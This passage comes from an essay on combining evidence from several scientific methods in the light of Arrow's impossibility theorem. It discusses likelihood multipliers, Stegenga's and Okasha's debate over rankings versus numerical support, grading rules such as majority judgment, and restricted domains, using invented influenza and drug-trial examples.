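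A mechanical treatment can keep the likelihoods. Suppose outbreak patterns and animal experiments provide positive likelihoods, while clinicians can only rank the hypotheses. The panel can multiply the two likelihoods and use the clinicians' ranking to break ties. This always produces a ranking, respects unanimity and compares any two hypotheses without considering the others. No method is a dictator, because either likelihood can outweigh the other and both together can outweigh the clinicians. But exact ties between products are rare, so the clinicians would hardly ever affect the result. The theorem doesn't rule out this treatment, but the panel still has no idea how much a bare ranking should count against a likelihood ratio.

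### Log-likelihoods with an unknown multiplier

The argument about separate interval scales also limits the use of likelihoods when a method's log-likelihoods are off by an unknown multiplier. An unknown constant factor in the likelihoods themselves is harmless. Suppose a laboratory's database lists every ferret $k$ times, and nobody knows $k$. Anyone who treats the entries as separate animals will raise the true likelihood to the power $k$, and so multiply the log-likelihood by $k$. A similar error arises when ferrets infect their cage-mates and researchers analyse them as independent cases.

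In the influenza example, suppose the models' log-likelihoods need multiplying by an unknown number before they are correct, while the other two methods' likelihoods are right as they stand. The products then depend on the multiplier:

| Multiplier for the models | Contact | Droplet | Airborne | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0120 | 0.0160 | 0.0075 | Droplet |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.0032 | 0.0038 | Contact |
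| 4 | 0.00077 | 0.00013 | 0.00094 | Airborne |

Now let every method have an unknown multiplier of its own. Write $\ell_i(H)$ for the log-likelihood that method $i$ reports. The correct value is

$$a_i + b_i\,\ell_i(H), \qquad b_i > 0$$

where $a_i$ comes from the harmless constant factor and $b_i$ is the multiplier. If the panel knows neither, and wants a rule whose verdict does not depend on them, then the rule must survive every separate stretch and shift. Those are the rescalings of separate interval scales, so only order survives. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 becomes a ratio of 6 if the multiplier is about 4.4, and the rule cannot treat the two differently. If it also ignores other hypotheses, respects unanimity and always returns a ranking, then one method is a dictator.

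The derivation still works even though a probability cannot exceed 1 and its logarithm therefore cannot exceed 0. The derivation stretches the scores of two hypotheses to match another pair, which might push a third hypothesis's score above 0. But the rule ignores the third hypothesis when it compares the other two, so we can first move its score below theirs, where it stays after the stretch.

A multiplier that all the methods share does no harm, because it scales every sum of log-likelihoods equally. The panel therefore needs to know only the ratios between the multipliers.

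Rough limits on the multipliers are not enough by themselves to escape the theorem. In the example, droplet comes first if the models' multiplier is below about 1.4, contact comes first between 1.4 and 3.1, and airborne comes first above that. A panel that knew the multiplier was between 1 and 1.4 could safely put droplet first in this case. But the theorem would still apply to a rule that had to give the same complete ranking after any stretch of up to 1.4, for every possible profile, because repeated small stretches can multiply to a stretch of any size. To use the limits, the panel has to give up ordered output and leave two hypotheses unranked whenever their order changes within those limits.

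## Can methods give more than rankings?

A panel that can multiply likelihoods escapes the theorem, so the theorem's importance depends on how often methods supply likelihoods. Stegenga thinks they seldom do. He argues that in much of empirical science, people can tell which of two hypotheses the evidence supports more, but not by how much.

### The argument from disputed likelihoods

Stegenga starts from the Bayesian measures of support that he finds most plausible, all of which require the likelihood, $p(e \mid H)$. Some contain it directly, and the rest contain the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, which is calculated from the likelihood using Bayes' theorem. A panel without likelihoods cannot calculate any of these measures.

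Some likelihoods are easy to find. If a hypothesis logically implies the evidence, the likelihood is 1, and if it rules the evidence out, the likelihood is 0. If the hypothesis is that 70 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, the probability of drawing a red one is 0.7. Stegenga accepts that restricting a panel to rankings would be a mistake in such cases.

Stegenga argues that most evidence is harder to assess than a ball drawn from an urn. Scientists have to weigh its quality, its relevance to the hypothesis, its theoretical plausibility and its agreement with other evidence, among other things. There are many equally rational ways to do this, and they contradict each other, so the likelihood often has no definite value. In support, Stegenga cites the philosophers of science John Earman, who thought that likelihoods were as hard to assign as priors, and Clark Glymour, who thought that definite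 ones were rare. Scientists can often still tell which hypothesis has more support, so Stegenga concludes that in these cases it is reasonable to give a combination rule only rankings.

An invented drug trial shows how this could work. Let $H_1$ be that the drug works and $H_2$ that it does not. If the researchers kept their records straight, their result had a probability of 0.6 under $H_1$ and 0.1 under $H_2$. If they mixed up the records, it had a probability of 0.4 either way. Write $q$ for the probability that they mixed them up. The likelihood ratio is then:

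$$\frac{0.6(1-q) + 0.4q}{0.1(1-q) + 0.4q}$$

An assessor who sets $q$ at 0.2 gets a ratio of 3.5, and one who sets it at 0.5 gets a ratio of 2. Their disagreement may be impossible to settle, but both rank $H_1$ first, as would anyone who sets $q$ below 1.

Other disputes about quality can reverse the ranking. Suppose the treated patients did slightly better than the others, and the worry is instead that doctors steered healthier patients towards the drug. If they did, a slight improvement might have a probability of 0.9 under $H_2$ but only 0.4 under $H_1$, because a working drug given to healthier patients should have produced a larger difference. With the other figures unchanged, the two likelihoods are equal when $q$ is 0.5. Assessors rank $H_2$ first if they put $q$ above 0.5, and $H_1$ first if they put it below.

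Stegenga anticipates the worry that his argument also undermines rankings. He answers that an exact measure requires more than a ranking does, and that his doubts concern only the extra part. That is true of the mixed-up records, but the dispute about healthier patients leaves the panel without even an agreed ranking.

Agreement with other evidence also does not seem to belong among the reasons why likelihoods are indefinite. If the methods are independent given each hypothesis, one method's result does not change the likelihood of another's. Their agreement affects the verdict only when the panel multiplies the likelihoods, and counting it earlier would count it twice.

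### Criteria with more than one meaning

Rankings can also be disputed when scientists choose between theories. *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice* (Marcoci and Nguyen 2017) starts from Kuhn's view that scientists can share a criterion and still legitimately apply it in different ways. One scientist might call an equation simpler if it has fewer adjustable quantities, and another if its highest power of $x$ is lower. The curve $y = ax^9$ is simpler than the line $y = a + bx$ on the first reading, but not on the second.

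Okasha suggested treating each meaning of an ambiguous criterion as a separate criterion. Marcoci and Nguyen object that two scientists who disagree about what simplicity means would then have to agree that both meanings count. Instead, they let each scientist choose one meaning per criterion. If majority rule then produces a cycle, the scientist can take this as a sign that something is wrong with the chosen meanings, and replace some of them with others whose rankings differ on only a few pairs of theories. Marcoci and Nguyen conclude from simulations that this greatly reduces the threat from Arrow's theorem.

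Getting rid of a cycle can be too easy, though. Suppose one criterion ranks three theories A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Swapping any two neighbours in any one ranking removes the majority cycle. Of the six possible swaps, two put A first overall, two put B first and two put C first, so the choice of swap determines the winner. Kuhn could accept this, because he expected rational scientists to reach different conclusions. But a panel that reinterpreted its evidence in this way could recommend whichever hypothesis it liked.

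### The weak and strong theses

Prompted by a reviewer, Stegenga distinguishes two claims in a footnote. The weak ordinality thesis is that it is better to assume in particular cases that there is only a ranking, because exact measures of support are not always available. The strong ordinality thesis is that a ranking is the only thing we can know we always have.

Stegenga says that a general defence of using only rankings needs the strong thesis, but that his argument supports only the weak one. The strong thesis requires the further assumption that nobody without an exact measure can have more than a ranking. He knows of no general way to get information between a ranking and an exact measure, but he does not claim to have shown that there is none. He suggests that there may be no general fact about how much information evidence provides.

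This is a large concession. The paper's introduction even describes most real cases as "yielding at best rather vague, imprecise values for likelihoods", and a vague value can be more informative than a ranking. In the first version of the drug trial, two assessors who put $q$ at 0.2 and 0.5 can agree that the likelihood ratio is between 2 and 3.5. That rules out ratios of 1.1 and 100, though both would give the same ranking.

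### What a panel already knows about its methods

Lehtinen points out that a panel has already compared its methods in deciding which to include. He thinks a method's weight should depend on its relevance and reliability. He agrees with Stegenga that scientists have no universal criteria of relevance, but considers this too weak to show that they cannot compare methods at all.

Gelman and O'Rourke (2024), in *Statistics as a social activity*, agree that researchers must evaluate the quality of data to decide what to include, but warn that weighting studies by a quality score can be disastrous. A panel may therefore correctly judge that a method deserves inclusion and still have no good way to score its quality. This supports both Lehtinen's claim that some comparison is unavoidable and Stegenga's doubts about how precise the comparison can be.

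Lehtinen also directs his complaint about wasted information at Stegenga. As he reads Stegenga, a panel should reduce every method's output to a ranking whenever one method supplies only a ranking. Lehtinen sees no good reason for this. An election may have millions of voters, but a panel will probably never consider more than about a dozen methods, so it has time to examine what each one provides. Gelman and O'Rourke similarly object that reducing each study to a single summary figure loses much of its information. They would rather analyse the raw data from many studies together.

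Lehtinen uses climate models to show that methods can sometimes provide comparable numbers, since the models all estimate future temperatures in degrees. Their forecasts are easy to compare, but they don't measure support for a hypothesis. To say how strongly a forecast of three degrees supports one hypothesis over another, a panel needs to know how large the model's errors tend to be.

Lehtinen advises against combining methods without any information about how they compare, and he supports this advice with a dilemma. He argues that majority rule and similar rules give the methods equal weight, which is already a judgement about how they compare. If Stegenga's theorem covers these rules, Stegenga has allowed comparisons between methods after all, and if it does not, the theorem is irrelevant. The dilemma is not convincing, because the theorem covers majority rule whatever someone's reason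 for using it, and the rule can still produce a cycle when the methods deserve equal weight.

The advice not to combine evidence is also hard to follow for people who have to act. Lehtinen notes that policy makers may need to evaluate conflicting evidence. If a panel gives a hospital three separate rankings, the hospital still has to decide which precautions to take, so someone else ends up combining the evidence. Lehtinen recommends looking more closely at the evidence and how researchers produced it, instead of applying a mechanical rule. That is sensible when there is time, but some conflicts will probably remain.

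### Stegenga and Okasha on mixed scales

Stegenga argued in *Mind* in 2015 that criteria for choosing theories are measured on different types of scale. Lavoisier's oxygen theory was more fruitful than Priestley's phlogiston theory, for instance, but it makes no sense to ask whether the difference in fruitfulness was greater than that between Aristotle's and Oresme's theories of motion. Scientists can count the adjustable quantities in a curve to measure its simplicity, but there was nothing to count when biologists in the 1940s debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA.

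Stegenga concluded that a ranking and a numerical score can be compared only if they are commensurable, by which he meant that they share a scale. He suggested reducing the score to a ranking, since this is at least not arbitrary.

Okasha's reply about percentages shows that a shared scale is unnecessary, but it applies only when both criteria have numerical scores. It does not explain how to compare a score with a ranking, and Okasha accepted that such cases raise an interesting problem of their own.

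Stegenga also argued that measures of accuracy are conventional. Statisticians often score a curve by squaring its distance from each data point and adding up the squares, but they could use fourth powers instead. Okasha answered that this confuses choosing a measure with rescaling one already chosen.

Suppose one curve misses three data points by 3, 0 and 0, and another misses each by 2. The sums of squares are 9 and 12, so the first curve fits better. With fourth powers, the sums are 81 and 48, so the second fits better. Switching to fourth powers can therefore reverse the order, which a change of units cannot do. So if the freedom to choose a measure is a reason to distrust numerical scores, it is also a reason to distrust rankings.

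By the end of their exchange, Okasha and Stegenga held similar views. Okasha had claimed only that information richer than rankings is available in some cases, and he agreed with Stegenga that it is missing in others. Stegenga thought cases without comparable scores were ubiquitous, but neither surveyed actual research to find out how common each kind of case is.

### How much is a bare ranking worth?

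Stegenga knew of no work in voting theory on voters with different types of scale. In reply, Okasha mentioned two papers by Anna Khmelnitskaya, the second written with John Weymark. According to Hedden and Nebel's *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024), a theorem of Khmelnitskaya's shows that seemingly plausible requirements for combining different types of scale contradict each other.

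Such contradictions can arise even in a simple case. Suppose animal experiments provide likelihoods for the three influenza hypotheses, while clinicians only rank them. The panel gives the clinicians' ranking of any two hypotheses the same weight as a likelihood ratio of 2, so it follows the ranking unless the experiments favor the lower-ranked hypothesis by a ratio greater than 2.

| | Contact | Droplet | Airborne |
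|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood from animal experiments | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Place in the clinicians' ranking | Last | Second | First |

The experiments favour contact over droplet by only 1.5, so the panel follows the clinicians and ranks droplet above contact. The experiments also favour droplet over airborne by only 1.5, so the panel again follows the clinicians and ranks airborne above droplet. But the experiments favour contact over airborne by 2.25, which is enough to overrule the clinicians, so the panel ranks contact above airborne, completing a cycle.

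The same cycle can occur whatever factor above 1 the panel chooses, because two ratios just below the factor multiply to more than it. Unanimity also excludes irregular rules, such as one that follows the clinicians against a ratio of 1.5 but not against 1.2. So if the rule compares two hypotheses without regard to the third, treats all hypotheses alike and always returns a ranking, one of the two methods is a dictator, because either the clinicians always prevail or they can at most break ties.

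The panel can do better if it knows the clinicians' track record. Suppose the clinicians have ranked the possible routes for many earlier diseases, and researchers later established the true route of each. The clinicians gave the order airborne, droplet, contact for 40% of the airborne diseases, 20% of those spread by droplets and 10% of those spread by contact. The panel can then treat that ranking as evidence, with likelihoods of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying these by the likelihoods from the experiments gives 0.080 for airborne, 0.060 for droplet and 0.045 for contact, so airborne comes first.

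This method gives up Arrow's independence condition, because the likelihoods depend on the whole ranking. If the clinicians moved droplet to last place, their ranking might favour airborne over contact more or less strongly than before. The method also needs a track record, which may not exist. Hedden and Nebel propose a qualitative framework for comparing different dimensions instead.

### Numbers that do not measure support

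A method can also produce a number that does not measure how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis. Vieland and Chang (2018), in *No evidence amalgamation without evidence measurement*, argue that combining evidence is a form of measurement, and that the inputs and the output must be on the same scale of evidential strength. They compare this to finding the total length of a set of metal rods. Adding the rods' weights gives their total weight, but we can get the total length from this only if we know how weight relates to length for each rod.

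The main example is the p value, which many scientists use as a measure of evidence. It is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the actual data if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is usually that there is no effect. Two studies with 40 participants each look for a correlation between the same two variables. The first finds a correlation of 0.5 and the second finds 0.1, giving p values of 0.002 and 0.527.

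Multiplying the two p values gives about 0.001. This can't measure the combined evidence, because the product of two p values is never larger than the smaller one, so an additional study could never weaken the case against the null hypothesis, whatever it found. The statistician Ronald Fisher developed a method that corrects for this and gives 0.008. A more popular method averages the two correlations and calculates a new p value for all 80 participants, which gives 0.007. Both results are larger than 0.002, so the case against the null hypothesis looks weaker after the second study than after the first.

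Vieland and Chang doubt that this is right. If a prosecutor presents a DNA match and then a matching blood type, the blood type slightly strengthens the case, even though it is much weaker evidence than the DNA. A witness who saw the suspect somewhere else would weaken the case. The second study's p value of 0.527 might correspond to either kind of evidence, because a large p value can mean weak evidence against the null hypothesis or evidence in its favour. We can't tell which from the p value, because it is calculated without considering any rival hypothesis.

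Likelihood ratios do involve a rival. If we treat the observed correlation $r$ as normally distributed with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, as Vieland and Chang do for the null hypothesis, the ratio in favour of a true correlation of $R$ over no correlation is:

$$\exp\!\left[n\left(rR - \tfrac{1}{2}R^2\right)\right]$$

| Rival to the null hypothesis | First study | Second study | Both studies |
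|---|---|---|---|
| $R = 0.3$ | 67 | 0.55 | 37 |
| $R = 0.1$ | 6.0 | 1.2 | 7.4 |

The second study weakens the case for a correlation of 0.3 but slightly strengthens the case for a correlation of 0.1. The single p value did not show this difference. The combined result is also a likelihood ratio, so it is on the same scale as the inputs. Vieland and Chang mention this measure as one of several that statisticians use, but they do not endorse it, and they regard the problem of measuring evidence as unsolved.

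Their paper considers only repeated studies of the same design, and they expect combining different kinds of methods to be no easier. This does not clearly support Stegenga's restriction to rankings, because a panel that has only p values may lack rankings as well as likelihoods. We cannot tell from a p value of 0.527, for example, whether the study favours the null hypothesis over a particular rival.

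### Likelihood ratios known within limits

A panel that does not know the exact likelihood ratios can still combine methods if it knows limits on each ratio. Suppose three methods are independent given each hypothesis. The first favours $H_1$ over $H_2$ by a ratio somewhere between 2 and 5. The second favours $H_2$, with a ratio between 1/3 and 1/2, and the third favours $H_1$ by between 2 and 4. The lowest possible combined ratio is the product of the three lower limits, and the highest is the product of the upper limits:

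$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 \approx 1.33 \qquad\qquad 5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 = 10$$

The combined evidence favours $H_1$ whatever the exact values are. The assessors do not have to settle their disagreements about quality, as long as they agree on the limits.

The next table compares this case with two others in which the methods rank the hypotheses in the same way.

| Case | First method | Second method | Third method | Combined ratio | Verdict |
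|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 5 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 2 to 4 | 1.33 to 10 | $H_1$ |
| 2 | 2 to 5 | 1/20 to 1/10 | 2 to 4 | 0.2 to 2 | None |
| 3 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1/20 to 1/10 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.06 to 0.23 | $H_2$ |

The verdict differs in all three cases, so it depends on more than the rankings. The extra information is the intermediate kind that Stegenga left open in a footnote. Where it is available, a panel has more than a ranking even without exact likelihoods.

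If a panel knows only that a method ranks $H_1$ above $H_2$, that method's likelihood ratio could be anything above 1. If another method ranks $H_2$ above $H_1$, its ratio could be anything between 0 and 1. The product of the two could be any positive number, so the panel cannot tell from the rankings which hypothesis the combined evidence favours. But if the panel also knows that the second method's ratio is at least 1/3, a ratio above 3 from the first method is enough for the combined evidence to favour $H_1$. Such limits are often easy to defend, since hardly anyone would claim, for example, that an experiment on ten ferrets could favour one route of transmission by a million to one.

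Limits become less useful as the number of methods grows. In the first case, the panel knows the three ratios to within factors of 2.5, 1.5 and 2, and so their product to within a factor of 7.5. With ten methods whose ratios are each known to within a factor of 2, the combined ratio could vary by a factor of 1,024. The ten ratios are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, but a panel can't work out how unlikely that is from the limits alone.

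The limits must also allow for mistakes in the statistical model behind each likelihood. Gelman and O'Rourke point out that adding log-likelihoods is correct only if nobody questions the model. For example, if researchers treat ferrets that infected their cage-mates as independent, their range will be too narrow, and the panel might be confident in the wrong verdict.

With three or more hypotheses, limits may give only part of a ranking. Suppose the combined likelihood is between 0.4 and 0.6 for contact, 0.3 and 0.5 for droplet, and 0.2 and 0.35 for airborne. The panel can rank contact above airborne whatever the exact values, so the three are not tied, but it cannot rank droplet against either of the others. The panel's verdicts can never form a cycle, because they hold for every set of values within the limits, and each set produces an ordinary ranking.

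As with limits on the multipliers, the panel gives up a complete ranking. If it must have one, it could use the midpoint of each range, which would put contact first at 0.5, droplet second at 0.4 and airborne last at 0.275. But the order of contact and droplet would then depend on the decision to use midpoints, which the evidence does not support.

*Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?* argues that escaping Arrow's theorem requires implausibly fine distinctions between the virtues of theories, such as simplicity and unity. It offers proofs for virtues measured on any combination of scales. The objection is plausible for virtues like unity, which nobody knows how to measure precisely, but it is weaker where a well-tested statistical model provides likelihoods. It also concerns rules that rank theories by their virtues, and a panel willing to leave some hypotheses unranked can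 use much coarser distinctions, including ranges of likelihood ratios. Another option between rankings and exact numbers is to use grades such as "good" and "poor", which Boyer Kassem (2026) applies to scientific theories in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*.

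## Verdicts on a shared scale of grades

Each method could yield grades for the hypotheses instead of a ranking, with the same few grades used for every method. Suppose a panel chooses five grades: strong, moderate, weak, none and contrary. "None" means that the evidence has no bearing on the hypothesis, and "contrary" means that the evidence counts against it. The steps between grades need not be equal, but the panel can compare grades from different methods, which it cannot do with places in separate rankings. For example, strong support from outbreak patterns is more than moderate support from animal experiments. In Sen's terms, the methods share one ordinal scale.

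The next table adds invented grades to the influenza cycle.

| | Outbreak patterns | Animal experiments | Mathematical models | Points | Median grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Strong | None | Weak | 10 | Weak |
| Droplet | None | Strong | Contrary | 8 | None |
| Airborne | Contrary | Moderate | Moderate | 9 | Moderate |

Each method still ranks the hypotheses as before, so the majorities still form a cycle. But the grades show that the majority for droplet over airborne is weak. Droplet is one grade above airborne on outbreak patterns and on animal experiments, but three grades below it on the models. The last two columns give the results of two different rules. Both put airborne above droplet, which breaks the cycle, but one puts contact first and the other puts airborne first.

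### Adding up the grades

The points column gives 5 points for strong, 4 for moderate, and so on down to 1 for contrary. Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015), in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, propose this kind of rule for scientific theories. They start from a committee that has to choose between research proposals. Each member puts every proposal into one of several categories, from excellent to fail, and the chair adds up the category numbers. Gaertner and Wüthrich then replace the members with Kuhn's criteria and let one scientist give each theory a verdict on each criterion, from "very high" to "insufficient". If $s_i(H)$ is the number of points that method $i$ gives to hypothesis $H$, the rule is:

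$$H_1 \succeq H_2 \iff \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(H_1) \ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(H_2)$$

The totals always produce a ranking, and a hypothesis that every method grades higher gets the higher total. No method is a dictator, because the others can at least cancel its preference. As Gaertner and Wüthrich mention in a footnote, the unrestricted domain needs a long enough scale, because five grades cannot represent a ranking of six hypotheses without ties.

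When the rule compares two hypotheses, it ignores all others, as Arrow's independence condition requires. But it uses more than the order of the two, which the condition forbids, so it escapes the theorem in the same way as a rule that multiplies likelihoods.

If the panel split the droplet hypothesis into two by droplet size, the grades for contact and airborne would not change, unlike their points in a Borda count. This assumes that graders judge each hypothesis independently of the others.

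More seriously, the points treat all steps between grades as equal. If the panel made the step from weak to moderate worth three points instead of one, strong would be worth 7 and moderate 6. Airborne would then beat contact by 13 to 12, although no grade had changed.

Gaertner and Wüthrich cite a proof that adding points is the only rule that meets two conditions. The first is that raising a hypothesis's grade on some methods and lowering it on none must count in its favour. The second is that opposite differences cancel: if A is two steps above B on one method and three steps below B on another, the panel can replace these results with a tie and a one-step lead for B. The second condition assumes that a step is worth the same everywhere on the scale and for every method.

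Balinski and Laraki (2017), in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, doubt that the steps between ordinary grades are equal. Where judges score out of 10, as in diving, going from 9 to 9½ is much harder and rarer than going from 4½ to 5. Danish schools try to correct for this by assigning the numbers 12, 10, 7, 4, 2 and 0 to their six grades.

Gaertner and Wüthrich argue that the extra information comes from the scientist's project. An engineer who wants a more efficient engine can judge whether a theory is accurate enough for that purpose, not just whether it is more accurate than its rival. This gives "sufficient" a meaning beyond its rank among the grades, but it is hard to see why it would make the steps above and below "sufficient" equal.

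The result can also depend on the number of grades. In Gaertner and Wüthrich's example, Anna has three grades, "high", "sufficient" and "insufficient", worth 3, 2 and 1 points. On one criterion she grades theory $T_1$ high and $T_2$ insufficient. On the other two she grades $T_2$ sufficient and $T_1$ insufficient, so each theory gets 5 points. Peter ranks the theories exactly as she does on every criterion, but he has only "high" and "insufficient", worth 2 points and 1. He therefore has to grade $T_2$ high on the last two criteria, and $T_2$ wins by 5 to 4. Gaertner and Wüthrich are content with this result, because Kuhn expected scientists to differ. A hospital would probably be less content if its choice of precautions depended on how many grades its form offered.

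### The median grade

Boyer Kassem objects that the numbers in a points rule have no justification and that a single mistaken grade always affects the total. His working paper instead uses majority judgment, a rule that Balinski and Laraki designed for elections and for juries that judge wine or figure skating (*A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, 2007).

With three methods, the panel puts each hypothesis's grades in order and takes the middle one, the median. Airborne has two moderates and one contrary, so its median is moderate. The median is weak for contact and none for droplet, so airborne comes first. If two hypotheses have the same median, the panel compares their highest and lowest grades. A hypothesis wins if it at least matches the other on both and beats it on one. It also wins if both its grades lie between the other's, because the methods then agree more about it.

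Boyer Kassem illustrates the rule with an astronomer around 1600 who judges Ptolemy's theory, with the Earth at the centre, against that of Copernicus.

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very good |

Ptolemy and Copernicus both have a median grade of good. Ptolemy wins the tie because his other two grades, good and fair, lie between Copernicus's very good and bad. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus wins because his middle two grades are very good and good, while Ptolemy's are good and fair.

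According to Boyer Kassem, infinitely many rules for grades, including the points rule, meet his versions of Arrow's conditions. To choose between them, he adds a condition about errors. If hypothesis A comes out at least level with hypothesis B, changing the grades from a method that grades B above A should neither raise B's overall grade nor lower A's. No rule can guarantee this for every pair of hypotheses. Only majority judgment guarantees it for polarised pairs, where the higher a method grades one hypothesis, the lower it grades the other.

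Contact and airborne transmission are such a pair in the influenza example. Outbreak patterns are the only evidence that favors contact over airborne, and on that evidence contact is already graded strong and airborne contrary. No change in those two grades could raise contact's median or lower airborne's.

This protection is a drawback when an extreme grade is correct. The airborne hypothesis might get the grade "contrary" on outbreak patterns because they all but rule it out, and the median rule would still put it first. Irrelevant methods can also change the result. Suppose one hypothesis has the grades moderate, moderate and none, while its rival has strong, weak and weak. The first wins because its median is moderate and its rival's is weak. If the panel adds two methods that have no bearing on either hypothesis, both hypotheses get two more grades of "none". The first hypothesis's median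 falls to none while its rival's stays at weak, so the rival now wins. The points rule avoids this, since the added grades give each hypothesis the same number of points.

Unequal weights cause another difficulty, because they can make one criterion a dictator in Arrow's sense. If the astronomer counted simplicity three times, it would have three of the five votes, and its grade would always be the median. Under the points rule, the other criteria could still outweigh it, as with Lehtinen's weighted scores.

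A panel usually has several members, and the order of the calculation then matters. Boyer-Kassem gives a case with three scientists and three criteria, which is restated here with assessors in place of scientists and methods in place of criteria. G means good and F means fair.

| | A, first assessor | A, second | A, third | B, first assessor | B, second | B, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | G | G | F | G | G | F |
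| Method 2 | G | F | F | G | F | G |
| Method 3 | F | G | F | F | F | F |

If each assessor first finds a median grade for each hypothesis, A gets good, good and fair, and B gets good, fair and fair, so A wins. If the panel first finds the median for each method, A gets good, fair and fair, and B gets good, good and fair, so B wins. Pooling all nine grades for each hypothesis produces a tie, because each has four goods and five fairs. Boyer-Kassem prefers to start with each scientist's overall grade, since scientists may not mean the same thing by a criterion. Starting with the criteria lets the group give reasons for its verdict, but it works only if everyone defines the criteria the same way.

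### When one method grades generously

All this assumes that a grade means the same thing whichever method it comes from. But the person who grades the models might be generous, giving one grade more than the other graders would for equally strong evidence, or might prefer extreme grades. In every row of the next table, the models' ranking of the hypotheses and the other two methods' grades are unchanged.

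| Grades from the models | Contact | Droplet | Airborne | First by points | First by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Weak | Contrary | Moderate | Contact | Airborne |
| One step higher | Moderate | None | Strong | Contact | Contact |
| More extreme | None | Contrary | Strong | Airborne | Airborne |

Generosity changes the winner under the median rule from airborne to contact, even though it raises airborne's grade too. Both now have a median of moderate, and contact wins because its lowest grade is none while airborne's is contrary. Generosity does not change the order on points, since each hypothesis gains one point. It could have if airborne's grade from the models had already been strong, because that grade could not have risen. A taste for extremes does change the winner on points, with airborne ahead of contact by 10 to 9.

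The median rule therefore requires each grade to mean the same thing across methods, while the points rule requires a step between grades to be the same size in all of them. Balinski and Laraki prove a more general result about rules that meet basic requirements, such as treating all judges alike. If the judges share a scale, the only such rules whose results survive every order-preserving change to it are those that pick the grade at a fixed position, such as the median or the second-highest. If each judge has a private scale and the result must survive separate changes to each, no rule meets these requirements, a result they call Arrow's impossibility.

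A panel cannot tell from the grades alone whether the scale is shared. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, make a similar complaint about Sen's framework, which does not distinguish a real change in someone's well-being from a change in the scale used to measure it. Likewise, if the models' grades rise, the panel cannot tell from the grades alone whether the evidence or the grader has changed.

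Morreau's *Grading in Groups* concludes that combined grades sometimes reflect the graders' opinion when everyone is known to have the same thresholds, and otherwise often do not. But different thresholds can also help. Morreau's *Supergrading* describes a way of deriving rankings in which they separate more items. Suppose two graders both think A is better than B and B is better than C, but can only pass or fail each one. If the harsh grader passes only A and the lenient one passes A and B, their grades together separate all three. With identical thresholds, they could separate the items into only two groups. This example depends on the graders agreeing about the order, though, and methods whose rankings together produce a cycle do not agree.

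### What could make "strong" mean the same?

One precaution is to have the same person grade the evidence from every method, as Gaertner and Wüthrich's scientist does. A generous grader is then generous to all the methods, although they may still be kinder to the one they know best. The grader also has to decide what makes a ferret experiment as strong as a mathematical model. Gaertner and Wüthrich allow each criterion its own test. A theory might get a high grade for accuracy if its predictions match the data to a certain number of decimals, and for simplicity if its main equation can be written in closed form. They insist that once a theory has passed the test, "sufficient means sufficient". This states what the rule requires but does not show that anyone can do it.

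They also say that a panel should take grades at face value, because it rarely knows enough about the graders to treat one person's "good" as another's "very good". But that ignorance is just as much a reason to doubt that the two people mean the same thing by "good".

Written definitions of grades make it more likely that two people will grade the same study alike. On one pain scale that Balinski and Laraki describe, 7 means pain that interferes with sleep and that strong painkillers only partly relieve. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft's *Qualitative Grading in Science* notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses standardised qualitative scales for evidence, agreement and confidence. Such definitions do not by themselves make a "strong" from one kind of study equal to a "strong" from another.

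Likelihood ratios could give each grade the same meaning for every method. The panel might call support strong if the evidence is at least 20 times as probable under the hypothesis as under a fixed baseline hypothesis. Moderate could mean a ratio of 5 to 20, weak 2 to 5, none 1/2 to 2, and contrary anything below 1/2. But the grades would then also set limits on the likelihood ratios, and the panel could multiply those limits instead of taking medians.

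If the methods are independent given each hypothesis, including the baseline, contact's combined ratio in the original example is at least 20 × 1/2 × 2 = 20. Airborne's is below 1/2 × 20 × 20 = 200, so the grades alone don't determine which has more support. If the panel also knows that the outbreak patterns count against airborne by more than 20 to 1, airborne's combined ratio is below 1/20 × 20 × 20 = 20. Contact then has more support, but the median rule still puts airborne first.

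## Can every combination of rankings occur?

The theorem's proof requires that the rule accept every possible profile. If some profiles could never arise, the rule would not need to handle them, and a panel with only rankings might still meet the other conditions.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Arrow wanted a procedure that people could choose before they knew one another's preferences. The more they know in advance, the fewer profiles the procedure has to handle.

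### Why simplicity allows only one ranking

Morreau (2013) argues in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* that most profiles may be impossible in the choice between scientific theories. He uses a small model called Toy Science, in which theories and bodies of data are both sets of possible worlds. A theory is true if the actual world is in its set. It fits the data perfectly if the two sets share a world. Otherwise, the further apart their nearest worlds are, the worse the fit. A theory is as complex as the least complex world in its set.

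Three worlds form seven theories, which can be ranked in 47,293 ways. With two criteria, fit and simplicity, an unrestricted domain contains more than 2.2 billion profiles. But in Morreau's example the data come from only nine worlds, which form 511 possible bodies of data, so at most 511 profiles can occur.

All 511 profiles contain the same simplicity ranking, because new data can change how well a theory fits but not how complex it is. The possible fit rankings are also limited, because if one theory logically implies another, the implied theory fits at least as well whatever the data are. A straight line, for instance, is a parabola whose squared term is zero, so the best parabola never fits worse than the best line. Morreau sees no sense in requiring a rule to accept rankings that "get things impossibly wrong".

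Okasha largely accepts this criticism of his application of Arrow's theorem. He wonders whether a theory's simplicity is fixed, since the philosopher David Hull thought that a theory such as Darwin's is a lineage of ideas that can change a great deal over time. On that view, Copernicus's theory might have been more complicated and still have been the same theory. But Okasha shares Morreau's intuition that some criteria could not have ranked the theories differently, and calls such criteria rigid.

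### One fixed criterion and one free criterion

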